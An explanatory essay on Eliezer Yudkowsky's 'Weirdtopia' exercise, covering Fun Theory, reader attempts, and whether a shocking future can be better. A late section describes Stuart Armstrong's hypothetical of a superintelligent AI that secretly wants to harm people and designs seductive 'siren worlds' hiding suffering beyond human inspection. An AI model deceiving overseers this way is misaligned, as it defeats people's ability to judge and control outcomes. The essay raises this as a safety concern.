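# Weirdtopia: Yudkowsky's exercise in imagining strange but better futures

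## What is a Weirdtopia, and where did the idea come from?

The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky opened *Building Weirdtopia* (2009), a short post on the blog Overcoming Bias, by claiming that stories about ideal societies and stories about terrible ones both confirm the moral views their author started with. For example, a libertarian might imagine a perfect society where nobody initiates violence and everyone is free to start a business, and a terrible one where the government regulates everything. The libertarian would much rather live in the first, but libertarianism turns out to be right in both, so the libertarian learns nothing from writing about either.

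Yudkowsky suggested writing down three futures side by side. The Utopia is the ideal world as its author already pictures it. The Dystopia is bad because people there violate the author's principles. The Weirdtopia violates the author's moral expectations but is still arguably better than the author's Utopia. The author doesn't have to believe the strange world is better, but there must be a decent case that it is. This requirement is for people who want to work out what a good future would be like. Yudkowsky wrote that someone who only needs a setting for a science fiction story can put down anything that isn't obvious.

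### The science example

Yudkowsky filled in all three columns for one subject, the public understanding of science, and left the third column blank for five others.

In Yudkowsky's Utopia, most people have the equivalent of an undergraduate degree and everyone reads good popular science books. Every child over nine understands evolution and Newtonian physics, and the public treats great scientists like rock stars. In his Dystopia, people find science boring and possibly treasonous, public debate favours religion and crackpot theories, and the government has banned stem cell research. Both descriptions reflect the belief that scientific knowledge is good and that more people should have more of it.

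In the Weirdtopia, people keep science secret so as not to spoil the surprises. Nobody discusses it in public, though many people pursue it intensely in private. Groups that do research together put newcomers through fearsome initiation rituals, because people need them to feel that they have learned a secret of the universe. A stranger may know only very basic science but, like you, will have personally done revolutionary work in it, though the two of you can't compare notes.

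This secrecy goes against Yudkowsky's own strongly held view that "science" should mean the publicly accessible knowledge of humankind. He had even suggested that future generations would not count a paper as science if readers had to pay to see it. The secrecy is meant to protect discovery, so that everyone gets a chance at an experience that Isaac Newton had and no reader of a physics textbook can have. People in this Weirdtopia still love science, but they care more about finding things out than about having the results.

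Yudkowsky had raised the idea before, on 28 March 2008, in *To Spread Science, Keep It Secret*. There he argued mainly that secrecy would get more people to study science. People tend to value things more when they seem to be in short supply, which social psychologists call "scarcity", and Yudkowsky thought the effect was especially strong for information. He argued that because anyone may learn physics, people assume it can't be very important, and they join cults that guard their teachings instead. He asked readers to imagine having to pay $2,000 and go through a ceremony with torches, robes and the sacrifice of an ox before anyone would tell them about natural selection. They would find the theory brilliant, he wrote, and would laugh at the next cult that offered them something else. He added that initiates might have to piece together some of the evidence for themselves, which would be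 less efficient but more fun. By January 2009 fun had become his main argument, and he no longer mentioned recruiting more students.

That change helps the idea, because some of the objections apply only to using secrecy to recruit scientists. One reader in 2008 pointed out that British students were leaving science for subjects like media studies, which are just as open to the public, so openness could hardly be what put them off. Media studies could also become secret, which would cancel any advantage science had gained. Neither point counts against a Weirdtopia whose purpose is the pleasure of discovery. A practising scientist raised the more serious objection that research depends on open criticism by colleagues, and that secrecy would make science's existing flaws worse. Yudkowsky had partly conceded something similar in the post. He was not seriously proposing secrecy, "at least, not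 at the moment", because efficiency still mattered in fields such as medical research. The Weirdtopia therefore seems to need a society in which nobody is dying for lack of the next discovery, since otherwise it is hard to defend as even arguably better.

### Fun Theory and Orwell's complaint

The assumption is a natural one in the series that *Building Weirdtopia* belongs to. Yudkowsky called the subject of the series Fun Theory, an inquiry into what would make life worth living once today's main sources of suffering are gone. He wrote the series in December 2008 and January 2009, and LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence* lists 26 posts. "Fun" has a broad meaning here. LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, a page on the forum that now hosts the series, counts love, learning, challenge and beauty among the things people need, and warns against maximising any one of them alone. On a page of his own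 site, also titled *Fun Theory*, Yudkowsky worried that we might run out of fun over ten thousand or a million years, because a mind that became clever enough might see every new problem as the same old problem.

Writers have described many perfect societies but hardly any that a reader would want to move to. Yudkowsky thought this mattered outside literature, since people who can't picture a future worth living in won't work very hard to bring one about. He blamed some of the failures on simple errors. A writer imagines the moment a tired peasant learns he will never have to work again, but forgets to imagine his life two months later. Or the writer fills the perfect world with things people think they ought to enjoy, such as singing hymns.

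George Orwell had made the complaint long before, in an essay published as John Freeman (1943) in the left-wing weekly *Tribune*. Orwell agreed with the novelist H. G. Wells that the world would be better without war, poverty, dirt and disease, but asked whether anybody wanted to live in the hygienic, reasonable world Wells described. Jonathan Swift attacked human society with great force in *Gulliver's Travels*, but the creatures he admired, wise horses called Houyhnhnms, came out dreary. Orwell wrote that, like the inhabitants of other Utopias, they are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss". They have no quarrels or passions, and seem rather glad to die when the time comes.

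Yudkowsky quoted this passage with approval, but he and Orwell explained the failure differently. Orwell thought that human beings can't describe happiness, and perhaps can't imagine it, except by contrast. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* enjoy their dinner because for once they have enough to eat. He compared the inventor of a Utopia to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness means not having toothache. He concluded that socialists should know their general direction and leave the details alone. Yudkowsky blamed timidity. He thought that authors want to show how marvellous the world would be if everyone adopted their ideas, so they make it comforting and safe.

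If Orwell was right, shocking the author does little to solve the problem, because people who live in a shocking world will also get used to it and the contrast will wear off. The science example holds up fairly well, because a society that hides its discoveries can keep surprising its inhabitants as well as the reader. But the definition of a Weirdtopia doesn't require this, and a world could easily be strange to us but dull to live in.

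Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, later took up the same puzzle. Karnofsky observed in *Visualizing Utopia* that descriptions of utopia tend to sound dull and homogeneous, and that they also sound alien, since anything too far from the status quo makes many people uncomfortable. Karnofsky saw this discomfort as one of the reasons that describing utopia goes badly, while Yudkowsky thought that a description of a really good future ought to cause some discomfort.

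### Eutopia and the private story world

He made that argument in *Eutopia is Scary*, which he posted on 12 January 2009, about fifteen hours before *Building Weirdtopia*. Thomas More's "Utopia" comes from the Greek for "no place", while the "eu-" in "Eutopia" means "good". In Yudkowsky's usage, a Utopia is reassuring, unsurprising and dull. A Eutopia is a future that really is better than the present, and it would partly frighten us for that reason, much as our own time would frighten Benjamin Franklin. A Weirdtopia is only a guess at such a future, and it can be quite wrong.

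The exercise grew out of an attempt at fiction. Yudkowsky wanted to write a story set in Eutopia but disliked the self-indulgence of building a world to suit himself, so he wanted a better world in which he would be out of place. He was a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans), a public advocate of science and a libertarian, and he did not want a world that would leave a visitor with those views smugly satisfied. He also did not want to spoil the world on purpose, by giving it a dark secret or putting fanatics in charge, because that would have made it a dystopia, and other writers had already done those.

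Yudkowsky started the story world from what he called an absurd notion, inspired by a corny pun, about what a person would see on waking from cryonic suspension, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. (A reader guessed that the pun was "Bayesian Conspiracy", the name of a secret order in some of his short stories.) He then added every arguably good idea he thought of that offended him, but never knowingly made the world worse. One idea was to get rid of textbooks and make it rude to talk about science in public, because doing so would spoil it for others, like giving away the end of a film. He didn't say when he did this, so the 2008 post on secret science may have either drawn on the story world or contributed to it.

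The result surprised him because, at least in his imagination, the world worked better than anything he had dared to propose seriously. He noticed that he had designed all his serious proposals to look sober and safe, with everything voluntary and nothing likely to disturb anyone. He started to think that it might really be a good idea to abolish textbooks, because they take the fun out of science. He also now thought personal competition might be a legitimate motive, though it would once have appalled him as a zero-sum game. He began to worry about peace, democracy and market economies too, but broke off mid-word without explaining why. He wondered whether he had designed his old, reassuring picture of the future as good news for people in constant danger of death, and whether it would suit less frightened people badly.

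This is thin evidence. It is one man's report about his own mind, and readers could not judge whether the setting was any good because he had published only a glimpse of it. He also tried to repeat the exercise and could not come up with another world that shocked him as much.

Yudkowsky found the world so seductive that he had to make a serious effort not to lose himself in it. He suspected that this happens when a world fits a single person too well, which is odd, because he had built this one not to fit him. Perhaps he could only add ideas that already struck him as arguably good, so he was using his own taste to choose the things that were supposed to offend it. If so, his views did change, but less than he felt they had, and he discovered opinions he had already been half inclined to hold, which would still be worth knowing. He did exempt one of his old convictions from the experiment,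 since he leaned towards a loud and scary future only "so long as no one dies permanently".

### Cached thoughts

In *Building Weirdtopia*, Yudkowsky added that our moral sensibilities are not necessarily wrong, and that it is sometimes better to be right than to be new. He wanted to disturb them anyway because some are cached thoughts. LessWrong Wiki's *Cached thought* defines these as answers that people recall instead of reasoning out from scratch. The term comes from computing, where a program caches, or stores, a result to avoid repeating the calculation.

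Yudkowsky had introduced the idea in *Cached Thoughts* (2007). Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain that has to respond quickly can't do many steps in a row. He guessed that it relies largely on looking up stored answers. This is usually sensible, since no one could work out the whole of civilisation alone, but people also store answers that nobody ever checked. He told the story of a man whose know-it-all neighbour once said that the way to remove a chimney is to knock out the fireplace, let the bricks drop a level, knock those out, and repeat. Years later the man used this method on his own chimney, with bad results. Yudkowsky suspected that the man would have examined the method more carefully if he had thought of it himself. People also tend to finish the sentence "Death gives meaning to…" with a stored answer they haven't checked. Yudkowsky advised readers to stop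 their minds from filling in the usual answer for long enough to ask whether it is true, though he allowed that there may be no better one.

Someone describing a Utopia will mostly write out opinions they already have, many of them picked up from other people. They can fill in the Dystopia just as quickly by reversing those opinions. Neither method works for the Weirdtopia, so they have to think. The exercise doesn't guarantee new ideas, though, because people can remember a shocking idea as easily as a respectable one. When Yudkowsky offered secret science as a model of the exercise, he had already had the idea for at least nine months.

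Yudkowsky finished the series on 26 January 2009 with *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for authors and futurists. The list uses Orwell's remark about fuss to encourage writing a Eutopia loud enough to wake the neighbours. In a separate entry on the Weirdtopia, Yudkowsky wrote that uneasy authors can tell themselves the new world is only arguably better, and not really better, than their favourite Utopia. But he added, as he had not in the original post, that you are doing the exercise properly if you find your ideals changing.

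## How is the exercise done, and what happened when readers tried it?

You do the exercise for one area of life at a time. Yudkowsky wrote in *Building Weirdtopia* that an arguably better world is harder to come up with than a merely strange one, but that looking for the better one leads to more interesting answers.

Yudkowsky also mentioned a more ambitious version, in which you fill in several areas and make the answers fit together in one world. He recommended it for creating a story setting, but it is also a good check on the ideas, because something that sounds charming in one area of life may have ugly effects in another. If people keep science secret, for example, patients can't find out why a doctor prescribes one drug and not another.

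Yudkowsky allowed that our moral sensibilities may be right, and he also warned that the method isn't universal. Some interesting ideas don't fit the pattern, and some that fit it are bad, so an idea isn't good just because it offends you.

He left five areas for readers to finish, and filled in the first two columns with the views he had held before he did the exercise himself:

| Area | Utopia | Dystopia |
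|---|---|---|
| Economic | Trade is efficient everywhere, prices fall, and most people start their own business | Corporations use regulation to keep out competitors, finance works badly, and living standards stagnate or drop |
| Sexual | Nobody feels jealousy or embarrassment, the sexes are equal, and everyone tolerates everyone else's tastes | States ban gay marriage, prostitution is illegal, and 10% of women have never had an orgasm |
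| Governmental | People renounce violence and settle public questions by debate and voting | A tyrant or a small clique holds power and corrupts the elections |
| Technological | Everyone has a personal spaceship, a nanomedical package, a pet AI and a pony | The government has banned everything more complicated than a lawnmower, and there is no fuel for the lawnmowers |
| Cognitive | Brain implants are voluntary, and AIs far more powerful than people hurt only those who sign a consent form | A badly designed AI has killed everyone and is turning the universe into paperclips |

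Some readers noticed that most of these Dystopias look like the real world of 2009. One asked why the figure in the sexual Dystopia was 10% and not 90%, if that world was supposed to be as unpleasant as possible. It seems an author can fill in the Dystopia column with complaints about current events, without having to imagine anything.

### Working through the governmental row

Yudkowsky didn't break the exercise into steps, but his science example suggests some. First, you find a belief that the Utopia and the Dystopia both confirm, deny it, and look for some good that might result. Then you check whether the new world does any harm that your description leaves out.

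In the governmental Utopia, the main rule is that nobody may initiate violence. People settle other public questions by reasoned debate, in which every side can speak freely, followed by a majority vote. Private organisations produce the law and cooperate to enforce a very few global rules, such as a ban on slavery. In the Dystopia, politicians keep themselves in power by rigging electronic voting systems and intimidating voters, and people find it hard to move to another region.

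Both descriptions confirm the belief that a government is good when the people living under it have knowingly agreed to it, either by voting or by choosing where to live. If you deny this, you get a government that nobody chose. That is an ordinary tyranny unless it does some good, so you have to find a good it might serve, such as honesty. Elections attract people who want power, and candidates have a strong reason to tell voters what they want to hear. Someone who had never sought power, and didn't know they had it, would have no reason to pretend.

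A reader named Edward proposed roughly this in the comments, calling it "double-blind democracy". Every year the society picks a president at random and doesn't tell the president. Observers follow the president and write down anything that sounds like a decree, and it becomes law if it doesn't violate the constitution. The decrees take effect only when the year is over, so the president doesn't catch on. A small legislature handles treaties, wars and anything else that can't wait. Edward argued only that the scheme couldn't be worse than the current system, but the argument from honesty suits it well.

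The last step, checking for harm, matters because Yudkowsky had said in *Eutopia is Scary* that he didn't mean a Utopia with a dark hidden flaw, and double-blind democracy has several. The president never agreed to a year of surveillance. People joke and lose their temper in private, so a remark the president didn't mean could become law. The observers are a bigger problem, because whoever decides which remarks count as decrees has power that no voter gave them, which is close to the oligarchy in the Dystopia.

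You could let the public reject decrees it dislikes, but that would bring back the consent that the scheme was meant to do without. You could also choose the observers at random. Choosing officials by lot is probably the most defensible part of Edward's idea, but also the least strange. Another reader pointed out that ancient Athens was famous for it.

Another commenter also began by looking for "the common factors" of the two columns. For the economy, the commenter decided that both were about how easily people can enter a market, and so imagined a world where the economy is forbidden altogether and students furtively exchange notes in dark alleys. For government, the commenter thought both columns were about imposing one morality on everybody, but then imagined people who had plenty of everything and understood their own deeper wishes, and so had little left to disagree about. The commenter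 admitted that the result felt more like a repaired Utopia than a Weirdtopia. That seems right, since the commenter had found a belief the columns shared but never denied it.

### What readers wrote

The post drew about 300 comments, some of them years later. They amount to an informal, unplanned trial of the exercise.

A reader called Joe applied the science example to sex. In his world, an era of total acceptance has taken all the fun out of sex, because taboo turns out to matter to arousal as much as the unknown matters to curiosity. The public therefore demands a strict morality police, and everyone is supposed to seek out sexual thrills and also help punish anyone who does. As with secret science, people restrict something they love in order to enjoy it more, but this version would be much harder on anyone who didn't want to take part.

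One reader proposed a government under which people resolve every conflict by reaching consensus or moving away. Someone joked in reply, "I'm not moving. You move." The next suggestion was that both sides could move to different branches of the universe. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch. Two factions that can't agree would measure the spin of an electron. One faction would die instantly if the result was "left", and the other if it was "right". Each faction would then survive in a branch where its opponents are gone.

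The people in this world accept the arrangement because they believe in quantum immortality, the idea that you only ever find yourself in branches where you are still alive. If they are wrong, they are killing half the population on the toss of a coin. Even if they are right, the survivors in each branch have lost the other half, including any friends and relatives in it. This world is shocking, but the case for calling it better depends entirely on a disputed theory of what happens to people when they die.

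In Daniel Franke's economic answer, being rich is socially unacceptable, though people don't care about equality. They regard wealth as decadent and a kind of cheating, because they admire anyone who can stay safe and comfortable by their wits alone. Nobody owns land, and accepting the products of another person's labour is a vice. People share knowledge and techniques freely, and they respect someone as much for working out something well known as for discovering it first.

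This directly contradicts Yudkowsky's economic Utopia, which relies on comparative advantage, the principle that people are better off when they specialise and trade. Franke also gave self-reliance a purpose, since people who have to look after themselves become very capable. But he didn't explain what happens to people who are too ill or old to do so.

One commenter complained that few of the answers were strangely appealing in the way that secret science was. Those who replied agreed, blaming "premature search-halts", meaning that people had stopped looking too early, and reminded readers that they didn't have to go with their first idea. The bluntest critic wrote that most of the entries were random science fiction, much of which other writers had already done, or plain old Utopias and Dystopias. This critic gave credit to only four: Joe's morality police, the splitting universe (which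 the critic attributed to Mike Blume), Edward's double-blind democracy, and a line by Tomasz.

Tomasz had imagined a future in which groups based on shared sexual fetishes replace religions and nationalities, and the Middle East is still at war, now between two of the fetishes. This is a good joke, but nobody would call a permanent war better than peace. Answers seem to have earned credit partly for being surprising. Franke's answer got no credit, though it has a better claim to meet the standard for Fun Theory.

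Most readers also departed from the exercise by taking Yudkowsky's first two columns and adding a third. A Weirdtopia is supposed to violate its own author's expectations, so a world that offended Yudkowsky but suited the reader was just the reader's Utopia. One reader thought Yudkowsky's sexual Utopia was already pretty weird. Another imagined a future without a sex drive, in which a few people still have sex as a hobby with a reputation somewhere between Civil War re-enactment and juggling. A third reader found this more efficient than weird. One reader objected to secret science, saying that the point of finding knowledge was to share it later.

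### Later answers and the word "arguably"

Some later answers came with better reasons. One reader proposed cutting a very long life into ten-year pieces separated by long hibernations. Only a small fraction of people would be awake at any time, so the world would feel less crowded with strangers, and history might read more like a story. The reader also wondered whether this arrangement would comfort people who feel that death gives life meaning. People whose schedules didn't match would lose each other, though the reader thought there was plenty of room to vary the plan.

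Another reader suggested that people should have to master each stage of technology before using the next. You would have to learn to ride a horse or drive a cart before getting a car, and to use a flint before getting matches. This would make people appreciate what they have and preserve old skills in case civilisation collapsed. When someone asked what you would need to master to get life-extending treatment, the reader agreed to exempt medicine, because otherwise the world would be a simple Dystopia. Restricting access to medicine is also a weak point of secret science.

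Others added strangeness for its own sake. One reader imagined an absolute monarchy in which foster families raise the ruler's children, who don't know their parentage. When the children come of age they face hidden tests, and those who fail die. Another reader asked why the society couldn't pick members of the population at random. The author gave several reasons, including the touching reunion when a child succeeds, and added that random selection "wasn't weird enough".

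Readers also disagreed about how good a Weirdtopia has to be. The argument started with a world in which everyone is celibate every other year. One reader objected that a Weirdtopia must be recognisably an improvement. Another answered that it only had to be a possible improvement, because a world that was better beyond doubt would just be a Utopia. A third distinguished a world that might be better from one that is definitely better but seems so only once you get over your initial disgust. Someone then defended the celibate years, arguing that people would have fewer distractions and plan their lives better, but admitted that they didn't think it would be an improvement.

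Yudkowsky's wording favours the looser reading, since he asked only for something "arguably-better". But almost anything is arguable if its author needn't believe it, so it is hard to say that an entry has failed. The stricter reading would make the exercise more informative, though hardly any of the answers would pass.

Very few readers tried to make all their answers fit one world. One who did started from secret science and ended up with a caste system. The successful researchers live like gods. Those who failed their initiation run the technology like priests, with elaborate rituals, because they don't fully understand it. Elections continue, but everyone knows the winner beforehand and the winner has no power. Criminals fight to the death as gladiators and then get new bodies. People who don't want to learn anything can let an AI use their bodies for farm work while their brains enjoy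 simulated pleasures.

Yudkowsky had avoided all this in his short description by assuming that any stranger you meet has done revolutionary work in science. This reader asked what would happen to people who hadn't, and the answer made secret science look much worse.

### Weirdtopias in fiction

Readers also looked for Weirdtopias in existing fiction. Neal Stephenson's *Anathem*, in which scientists live shut away in something like monasteries, came up in the comments on the post. One commenter doubted that Thomas More had meant *Utopia* as his personal ideal and suggested that, if he hadn't, it might be the original Weirdtopia.

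A separate LessWrong discussion from December 2010, *Weirdtopias in science fiction*, produced a longer list. It includes Frederik Pohl's "Day Million", whose narrator stresses how much people enjoy a world that would make little sense to us, and William Tenn's "Winthrop Was Stubborn", in which time travellers are stuck in a future that its inhabitants find delightful. B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* is also on the list, as a book weird enough that quite a few people took it for a Dystopia.

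The best fit is probably R. A. Lafferty's pair of stories about a people called the Camiroi. Their law limits the audience at a play, concert or sporting event to 39 people, so that citizens take part instead of becoming mere spectators. A father loses his citizenship if he turns to specialists twice in five years for something he should be able to do himself, such as simple surgery. Camiroi schools make children extremely intelligent and self-reliant, though a few die along the way. The course on world government consists of governing a world for three or four months. Lafferty shows both the benefit and the harm, so readers can argue about whether the harm is too great.

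Another favourite, Jorge Luis Borges's story about Babylon, is harder to defend by that standard. In the story, a lottery grows until it controls every part of everyone's life. That is strange, but nobody who nominated the story explained why the lottery would be better than an ordinary government.

### Why the third column is hard

When LessWrong ran the post again on 1 February 2013, one reader reported having a very hard time with the exercise because writing the Utopia and the Dystopia first made it difficult to think about anything else. The reader compared this to being told not to think about grasshoppers or zebras.

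One commenter suggested that people who got stuck start from "the dystopia, except in a good way!" Most Dystopias grow out of dreams somebody really had, so you try to recover the dream and leave out whatever made it horrible. Another commenter was sceptical, arguing that Dystopias are bad partly because they make people crueller and more submissive, and asked what *1984* would be like "in a good way".

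One of the readers' answers kept the constant surveillance but let everybody see all the information, so nobody, including the government, had any secrets. Another kept the hostile superpowers, on the theory that rivalry is fun, as it is between the two sides in an online game, and let each group rewrite history to make its own past more heroic. In a third, the authorities tell you where to live and what work to do, and they always choose well. The commenter asked whether most people would want to start house-hunting if we had always lived like that.

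The trick makes the exercise easier because a Dystopia already violates its author's values, so the author only has to find the good in it. But the author may simply assume the good. For example, an authority that always picks the perfect house for you is by definition better than house-hunting. The hard question is whether any real authority could do it.

Psychologists have found something similar to the 2013 complaint in the laboratory. In experiments Thomas Ward published in 1994, college students imagined animals from other planets. Most invented creatures with sense organs, limbs, and matching left and right sides, much like animals on Earth. A year earlier, Steven Smith, Ward and Jay Schumacher had shown people a few examples before asking them to invent creatures. People tended to copy features of the examples, even when told to make something different. If people imagine societies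 the same way, two finished columns could well limit what they put in the third.

One reader's attempt shows how this can happen without the author noticing. The reader wrote a short story, "Round Robin", set in a society where men move from family to family and help raise other men's children. One critic said it avoided looking like a horrible Dystopia only because the author hadn't shown how the men felt about leaving their own children behind. Another noticed that the women stay at home with the children in the author's Weirdtopia, just as they do in the author's Utopia. The author hadn't seen this until the critic pointed it out, and admitted tending to think of men as hunters and women as nesters.

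No one seems to have run an experiment on the Weirdtopia exercise itself. The comments can't replace one, because the commenters were volunteers who had read Yudkowsky's example and each other's answers. A simple test would be to have one group write all three columns and another write only a strange but better world. Judges who didn't know which group was which would then rate the results for originality and for how good a case the author had made.

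## Does a future that offends your values have any claim to be better?

In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argued that we should expect a good future to shock us. He imagined bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin was clever and forward-looking, and would probably agree that life has improved. But Yudkowsky thought our world would also disgust and frighten him, including some of its improvements. If the next few centuries go well, the people living then will differ from us roughly as we differ from Franklin. So some of what is good about their world would shock us too, at least if we had no time to get used to it.

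Yudkowsky takes his examples from the past. Films from the 1940s and 1950s seemed more alien to him than modern films set hundreds of years in the future, because a man in a 1950 film might slap a woman. In the sixteenth century, people set fire to cats for entertainment. He expected readers to object that this only shows how disturbing the past is. He answered that hindsight misleads us, because we see history as moving from absurd conditions to normal ones and forget that what we consider normal would have looked absurd to earlier people.

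The objection still has some force, because a man who enjoyed watching a cat burn might find us silly for minding, but not frightening. The argument works better for changes that broke a rule people cared about. One reader of *31 Laws of Fun* suggested gay marriage and Barack Obama as examples.

Franklin may also have been a poor example. A commenter pointed out that Franklin had wanted his body preserved in Madeira wine so that he could see the future, and guessed that today's world would shock him less than it shocks most people now alive. Another doubted that the shock would last, since Charles Darwin had described how quickly people from isolated islands adapted to the modern life of his time. But Yudkowsky said only that a better world should shock you "at least at first", so neither point weakens his argument much.

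### How much does shock tell you?

You can't conclude that a future is good because it shocks you, even if good futures are shocking. Yudkowsky called "I shock you therefore I'm right" one of the most annoying of all non-sequiturs. He wrote that most possible changes make things worse, and that very few discomforts come from things getting better.

Suppose there are 10,000 conceivable changes to society and 100 of them are improvements. Suppose also that 80% of the improvements shock us, and so do 60% of the other changes.

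| | Shocks us | Doesn't shock us | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| All other changes | 5,940 | 3,960 | 9,900 |
| Total | 6,020 | 3,980 | 10,000 |

A change picked at random has a 1% chance of being an improvement. If we learn that it shocks us, the chance rises to 80 in 6,020, or about 1.3%. Shock is therefore very weak evidence of improvement, and it would be evidence against improvement if more than 80% of the changes that aren't improvements shocked us. This could easily be true, since famine and torture are shocking too.

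But anyone who refuses to consider shocking changes will miss 80 of the 100 improvements, so these changes are worth looking at even though nearly all of them are bad. In *Free to Optimize*, another post in the series, Yudkowsky described the idea of respecting the past just because it is the past. At first this seemed completely Luddite to him, and he would not easily have thought of looking there, but he liked the idea very much once he saw it.

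The exercise has to rely mostly on its requirement of a decent case for the new world to separate improvements from mistakes. Suppose you can make such a case for half of the shocking improvements, but for only one in twenty of the other shocking changes. That leaves 40 improvements and 297 mistakes, so an idea that passes has about a 12% chance of being good. How much the requirement helps depends on how well you can tell a good case from a bad one.

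### Improvement or drift?

All this assumes that some of what would horrify Franklin really is better. A commenter on *31 Laws of Fun* asked how we know that. Perhaps Franklin's moral thinking was more rational than ours, and our world would horrify him because parts of it are horrifying.

The fact that people's values have moved closer to yours over time doesn't by itself show that they have improved. If moral opinions merely drifted, with no tendency to improve, each generation would still judge the past by its own opinions and see history as a slow approach to them.

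When LessWrong reran Yudkowsky's post in 2013 as *[SEQ RERUN] Eutopia is Scary*, one commenter proposed sending Thomas Carlyle, the Victorian essayist who despised democracy, to our time. The commenter wrote that our world would horrify and disgust Carlyle but not surprise him, and that he would say "I told you so". The commenter thought at least a few Romans would have said the same about Europe in the Dark Ages, and many of us would agree with them. Decline could horrify a visitor as much as progress could, so we need some reason besides Carlyle's or Franklin's horror to think the changes were good. Carlyle's horror wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, though, who never claimed that every change was for the better.

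The same commenter imagined taking a freezing peasant from around the year 1000 back to the public baths of ancient Rome. The peasant would have a better life in the earlier period, but the worship of many gods would horrify him. This shows that a better world can be shocking even if morality doesn't improve over the centuries. But it doesn't support Yudkowsky's stronger claim that a good future would discomfort us *because* it is better, since the peasant is shocked by the gods and not by the baths that improve his life.

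Another commenter wanted a label on words like "right" to show whose standard the speaker is using. The world may have gone right by our standards, but probably not by those of someone from the past. The definition of a Weirdtopia is ambiguous in the same way, because a world could be arguably better by its author's current values, or only by values the author might come to hold.

A reader of *31 Laws of Fun* argued that people's terminal values, the things they want for their own sake, have hardly changed since Franklin's time. Franklin, as an Enlightenment thinker, already cared about political liberty and scientific truth. On this view, some of what would horrify him about the present really is bad, such as nuclear bombs and global warming. The rest would horrify him mostly because people have dropped taboos that kept them from getting what they valued more deeply. Someone replied that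 the people who held those taboos probably counted them among their terminal values.

That reply is hard to answer in general, because there is no agreed way to tell a deep value from a deeply held taboo. In some cases you can test whether people give up the taboo when they hear the arguments. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky in roughly this way, saying that some changes would horrify Franklin at first even if others could eventually convince him they were improvements. Franklin did change his mind about at least one large moral question. He owned slaves for much of his life but was president of an abolition society when he died. The test won't settle every case, though, since Carlyle heard many arguments for democracy and went on despising it.

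The clearest improvements seem to shock people least. A commenter gave the example of vaccines, which would be among the things least likely to disgust Franklin, who lost a four-year-old son to smallpox and regretted not having him inoculated. If the improvements that shock people are mostly the disputed ones, my figure of 80 in 100 may be too high. If the figure is 50, a shocking change has only about a 0.8% chance of being an improvement, which is lower than the chance for a change picked at random.

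### When your ideals change

In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky counted it as a sign of success when your ideals start to change, as his had. A commenter named Robin told him that the surprising appeal of his private story world was evidence against the opinions it offended, and suggested he write about that world. Yudkowsky replied, "I did and I did."

One reader of *Eutopia is Scary* had a similar experience. He guessed that people in the future would give up sexual fidelity, perhaps by removing jealousy from their minds, and wrote that waking up in such a world would leave him "disgusted and afraid". Less than two years later he was happily polyamorous, meaning that he and his partner were free to have other relationships. He said he had decided that jealousy was not a part of himself he liked. As a software engineer, he also thought polyamory was better engineered, because attraction to someone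 new no longer caused a crisis. But he had been trying polyamory for only a couple of months, and he added that his brain might still be piecing together "the optimally self-congratulatory story".

Another reader, while still religious, would have predicted with some sadness that everyone in the future would be an atheist. After losing the religion, this reader thought the prediction should have been a clue. Perhaps people sometimes dread an idea because they already half believe it. But both readers moved towards opinions common on the forum they were reading, so they may just have picked them up there. Readers whose opinions stayed the same also had less reason to write in.

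An idea can also be appealing for reasons that have little to do with whether it is good. One commenter imagined a Brotherhood that takes in children and educates them in return for a lifetime of work. It decides where they live, scores everything they do and whips them when they fall short. The commenter found it scary "how incredibly appealing" this was, and thought it sounded more fun than the present, partly because nobody could choose to procrastinate. Someone replied that it resembled Sparta, which has fascinated many people, most of whom never had to live there.

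Yudkowsky gave a reason to distrust this kind of attraction in "Seduced by Imagination", posted on 16 January 2009, four days after he described his own. According to the summary that MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Seduced by Imagination* passed on, very specific pleasant scenarios can drain our emotional energy, make our real lives seem pale and "make us forget what we don't know". The last matters most for the exercise, because a detailed world feels like something you have found out about, even though you made up the details. *31 Laws of Fun* ends with a similar warning, so it tells readers both to welcome a change in their ideals and to beware of the worlds that might cause it.

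### Siren worlds

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described a worse way for this to go wrong. He imagined a superintelligent AI that secretly wants to harm us but can only design future worlds and show them to us. If we approve of one, it becomes real. The AI would design what Armstrong called a siren world, which looks irresistible but contains terrible suffering in places too complicated for us to inspect.

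Armstrong thought that many LessWrong readers, himself included, might fall for a siren world that looked wrong and scary at first but hinted at something more. As they studied it, they would feel they were learning what they really valued, and every doubt would turn into another reason to admire it. This is very close to how Yudkowsky described doing the exercise properly, where people are also shocked at first and then find their ideals changing.

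If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searches all possible futures for the most appealing one might choose a siren world by accident, even without an evil AI. They might also choose what Armstrong called a marketing world, which hides nothing especially evil but is better at seeming good than at being good. An inspector might rate a world of puppets who announce their happiness all day above a world of people who are really happy, because happy people wouldn't do that.

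Armstrong proposed searching less hard, for example by taking the first acceptable world you find. You could also consider only the results of a few realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million possible worlds. Armstrong thought this was too few to be likely to include a siren world, as long as none of the decisions handed control to an AI that was trying to impress us.

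Someone filling in a Weirdtopia column considers far fewer ideas than that, so a siren world is very unlikely to turn up. A milder danger is that authors keep whatever appeals to them without considering the harm it would do. This could get worse if they let a persuasive machine do the imagining. One commenter asked Claude 4, an AI model made by Anthropic, to write a Eutopia based on Yudkowsky's essay. In the story, most people periodically erase their memories, and a woman called Maya is about to forget David, her partner of seven years. David and her sister answer her many doubts. They say, for example, that mental illness has nearly disappeared and that wars are impossible because nobody holds old grudges. These would be good reasons if they were true, but Claude invented the benefits along with the society.

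### Whose Utopia?

The first two columns of *Building Weirdtopia* reflect Yudkowsky's libertarian and transhumanist outlook. One reader with a different culture and politics agreed that the Dystopias sounded horrible but found most of the Utopias scary, sick or simply unattractive. The reader concluded that people can agree on a Dystopia much more easily than on a Utopia.

Another reason not to give shock much weight is that a libertarian and a socialist may each be shocked by the other's ideal society. If being shocking made a society better, each of these would be better than the other, which is impossible.

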